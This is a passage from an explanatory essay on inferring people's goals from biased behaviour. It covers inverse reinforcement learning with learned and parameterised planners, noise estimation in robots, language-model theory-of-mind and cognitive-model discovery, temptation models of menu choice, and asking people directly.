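The scoring was also lenient. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah explained that success mostly depended on finding the single most rewarding square. If a biased demonstrator eventually reaches that square, an observer can identify it even while ignoring the bias. Fred would be a harder case because he never quits.

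Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. They made a large difference only for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the first algorithm earned about 99% and the second about 76%. Known rewards are also hard to obtain outside a laboratory. Filan mentions a technique from experimental economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one, at least to someone who weighs probabilities correctly.

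No real person could supply 8,000 complete policies, each covering every square of a map. Shah and colleagues also say it is a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias in every task, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed with using the plain softmax model, because it gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which Shah saw as the main requirements. Shah accepted that an observer using the model would probably interpret a systematic mistake as a preference, and doubted that the 2019 paper would matter for aligning very advanced AI.

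### Putting biases on continuous scales

A learned planner has the further drawback that nobody can read the demonstrator's biases from its weights. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar raise this objection in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, and propose a hand-written planner with enough adjustable settings to cover many biases. Their example has three:

- *Flexibility* is how far someone will depart from a default way of acting to get a better result.
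- *Optimism* is how far someone's beliefs about how the world works lean towards versions in which things go well.
- *Adaptivity* is how readily someone accepts surprising changes in their own beliefs.

The first two follow the same pattern as softmax choice:

P(action) ∝ default probability × exp(value of the action / α)

P(version of the world) ∝ unbiased probability × exp(value in that version / β)

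Here a large α means little flexibility, the opposite of its meaning in earlier sections. Suppose two versions of the world are equally plausible and one is better for the person by 1. A neutral person, whose β is very large, gives each version a probability of 50%. An optimist with β = 1.25 gives the better version 69%, and a pessimist with β = −0.75 gives it 21%. Extreme settings of the scales reproduce simpler planners, including a perfect one and a random one.

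The paper tests this on simulated doctors who decide when to stop testing a patient and give a diagnosis. Half the patients have the disease, and each test is right 70% of the time. A doctor loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. A neutral doctor diagnoses the disease after three positive tests, when the probability of disease is 93%. Two biased doctors diagnose it after only two, when the probability is 84%. One is an optimist who treats each test as stronger evidence than it is. The other interprets the tests correctly but has low adaptivity, and so settles for less evidence.

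Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't tell these two doctors apart. It infers that a wrong diagnosis matters 2.7 times as much as a correct one to the first doctor and 2.6 times as much to the second, when the true figure for both is 3.6. The three-scale model correctly attributes one doctor's haste to optimism and the other's to low adaptivity. But the three-scale model also generated the simulated doctors, and the observer knew their rewards.

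The paper also applies the model to clinicians' decisions about when to order brain scans, using records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study. The estimate of β was 3.9 for all patients, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. The paper interprets these figures as showing that clinicians were less optimistic about patients at higher risk, but the last three values are so large that they all correspond to practically neutral beliefs. The researchers also chose the rewards, including the cost of a scan. If clinicians think scans are more worthwhile for older patients, the estimates could reflect that preference rather than a difference in optimism.

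The paper fixes the rewards because it examines how far people fall short of a given goal. An observer could also infer rewards within the framework, but the paper leaves open how well behaviour would then determine all the parameters. The example also uses exponential discounting, so it can't represent Fred or the gym member.

The default probabilities could represent the habitual diner from the previous section, though the experiments made all default actions equally likely. A diner with no flexibility and a default of 80% for lunch B orders B 80% of the time, whatever the lunches are worth. But a diner with α = 1 also orders B 80% of the time if the default for B is 92% and A is better by 1, or if the default for B is 50% and B is better by 1.39. Adding habit to the family lets the observer consider the right explanation, but the observer can't tell from these orders alone that it is right.

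### Noticing that nothing fits

Even a wide family of models will fail to describe some people, so an observer needs a way to notice when this happens. One check is to predict choices that were not used in the inference. The observer who mistook the diner's habit for impatience expected A about half the time when both lunches were far away. If the diner orders A only four times in the next 20 such choices, that prediction is doubtful, because the probability of four or fewer orders of A would be 0.6% if it were right.

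Passing such a check doesn't show that the inferred goal is right, because the method that predicts better can infer worse rewards. When Shah and colleagues trained the network and rewards together without a near-optimal start, the result predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves on maps with the walls rearranged. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. But planning with the rewards inferred by the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, while planning with those learned alongside the network earned 3%.

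Another approach is to estimate the noise level along with the goal, so that the observer becomes less confident when no goal explains the behaviour well. Fisac, Bobu and their colleagues have used this idea in robots that move around people and in robot arms that learn from being pushed.

For example, suppose the walker from the first section, who might be heading for A on the left or B on the right, is actually pacing while on the phone, and takes 12 steps left and 8 right. With the softmax noise parameter fixed at 2, the observer gives A a probability of 0.9997.

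If the observer instead starts by treating parameter values of 0, 1 and 2 as equally likely, 0 fits the pacing best. The observer becomes 74% sure that the steps are random and gives A a probability of only 62%. A robot with this estimate would have reason to keep its distance or ask.

The estimate doesn't reveal what the walker is doing. At a noise parameter of 0, the robot predicts the same behaviour for every goal, so the steps carry no information about the goal. Adding noise also doesn't add the missing phone call to the robot's hypotheses. It still helps the robot to know that it doesn't understand the walker, because most of the harm in earlier examples came from acting on a confident mistake.

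This protection fails when someone makes a mistake regularly enough that it looks like a preference, as with Fred's smoking or the diner's orders. The estimated noise then stays low, so the observer gets no warning.

However, if someone pushes a cautious robot's arm for a good reason that isn't among its hypotheses, the robot will treat the push as noise and learn little from it.

### Asking a language model for the missing entry

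After noticing a misfit, someone still has to think of a better explanation. Since 2025, several groups have done part of this work with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about why people do things.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build the observer's model separately for each question. In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The system must judge whether she believes they are fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 50%. The system then adds her goal and action, which help because arranging the roses makes sense if she thinks they are fresh.

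*AutoToM* uses a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest values for each variable and estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. On five sets of test questions, *AutoToM* averaged 81%, compared with 83% when people specified the models by hand and 63% for GPT-4o alone.

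The system can add only goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds, so it chooses from a catalogue and doesn't extend it. It judges a model by how certain the answer is, with a penalty for each extra variable, rather than by how well the model explains the behaviour. In Fred's case, this rule would wrongly reject hyperbolic discounting, because including it rightly makes the observer less certain that he wants to smoke.

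Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, give the language model more freedom by having it write short Python programs that might have produced the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the grid clockwise". They then use Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they match the actions. Each program gives its predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other actions, to allow for occasional departures from the program.

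In one test, ten people acted out ten such scripts on a grid, and 25 others watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. The method predicted the actions about as accurately as people did, though people were better at predicting actions in goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test suited the method because the actors had been told to follow scripts.

A program that orders lunch B out of habit is easy to write, so this approach could represent the diner. But it predicts actions without inferring goals, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge, so it wouldn't show which lunch the diner prefers. The approach could still help an observer by showing which actions are probably routine, and therefore poor evidence of what the person wants.

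Psychologists are using language models to look for new mechanisms in people's choices. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to using a model's poor fit to find a new entry for the catalogue. Researchers show a language model where a standard account of human choice fits badly and ask what mechanism might be missing. A second step turns the suggestions into code that researchers can fit to each participant's choices.

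Cognitive models that a language model proposes without restrictions can fit the data well but make little sense. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) therefore adds one component that rejects badly structured models and another that removes redundant parameters. The resulting models for three tasks performed about as well as models designed for each task. Without structural checks, the models tended to violate known constraints on behaviour, and their parameters were less consistently related to other measures of people's thinking.

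Behaviour alone may also point to the wrong mechanism. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) compared models of how people choose between gambles, some built from choices alone and others from choices plus records of what people said as they decided. Adding the records improved predictions of new choices and led to a different class of model for 69% of participants. Roughly, the models shifted from comparing the gambles directly to giving each an overall value. Better prediction supports the new mechanism but doesn't prove that it is the real one, as the network experiment showed.

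A language model may also start with a mistaken view of people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems, such as whether to take $5 or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

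In a second test, the models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each showed that someone liked a particular item. For instance, taking one sweet over two others is stronger evidence of liking it than taking the only sweet on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both were close to what Bayes' rule gives for a softmax chooser. So these models seem to assume, as people do, that others act sensibly, and they may make the same errors as the human judges described earlier.

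Liu and colleagues ran the second test in spring 2024, and newer models may do better. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models still maximise expected gains by default, but this finding is about the models' own choices, not their predictions of people's choices. Training on people's real choices may help. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained this way, whose explanations mention risk aversion and psychological biases as well as expected value. Naming possible biases is also easier than predicting a choice, so a model that predicts poorly might still suggest useful entries for a catalogue.

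### Evidence from other moments and other signals

An observer can also look for evidence that the unknown failing doesn't distort. Fred's choices during a craving don't reveal that he wants to quit, but his choices at other times might. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies this possibility with a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. A person first chooses a menu, and later picks something from it while facing temptation. In the model's standard form, each item has a considered value u and a temptation value v, and

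value of a menu = the highest u + v on the menu − the highest v on the menu

The person later picks the item with the highest u + v. Suppose a dieter gives salad u = 3 and v = 0, and cake u = 1 and v = 4. Someone else prefers cake, with u = 1 for salad, u = 3 for cake and no temptation.

| | Salad only | Cake only | Both | Picks from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter | 3 | 1 | 1 | cake |
| Cake lover | 1 | 3 | 3 | cake |

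An observer could never tell these two people apart by watching them eat from the full menu, but could by offering them a choice of menus, because only the dieter prefers the one without cake. Milli shows that an observer who ignores temptation can't recover people's earlier preferences from what they consume, but can do so efficiently by having them compare menus. Twenty items make more than a million possible menus, yet the number of comparisons needed for n items grows only as n² log n, or as n log n for an approximate answer.

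The result assumes a sophisticated person, meaning one who foresees temptation. A naive dieter would expect to choose salad from either menu, so would see no reason to avoid the one with cake. Asked in advance to choose between salad only and cake only, this dieter would still choose salad. The observer could learn that the dieter prefers salad on reflection, but not that the dieter might give in if cake were available. Treating the earlier preference as the person's goal also involves the same value judgement as before.

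On a social media platform, most of the observer's many signals are hard to interpret. A click may reflect interest, outrage or an accidental tap. Milli trusts one rare, deliberate signal, such as pressing "don't show me this", and uses it to learn how clicks, likes and replies relate to what people value. The observer then needs to assume only that people use that signal sensibly. Milli applied the method to millions of Twitter users. It is hard to say whether it recovered what they valued, because nobody had an independent measure and Milli assessed the results qualitatively.

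Other kinds of feedback can be useful at different stages. In Milli's experiments with robots, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the observer knew little about the reward function, and comparisons between two behaviours were better for refining it later. The kind of feedback someone chooses can also be evidence. Someone who switches a robot off probably expected it to do something worse than someone who only nudges its arm. But these methods mostly still treat each response as a softmax choice, so a failing that affects every kind of feedback will mislead the observer whichever kind it uses.

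The simplest way to learn what people want is to ask them. In the interview with Filan, Shah imagined an AI system that has to design a city. It would read about urban planning, survey the future residents, and regularly show its plans to the person in charge. If that person objected, it would explain what it had thought they wanted and change the plan. Filan suggested that watching people might supply a fifth of such a system's evidence about their wishes, and Shah expected the share to be much smaller.

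Asking has the weaknesses described earlier, since people's answers are also behaviour and can depend on when they are asked. But an assistant that asked Fred before ordering his cigarettes would let him correct any mistake about what he wants, which he can't do if it only watches him smoke.
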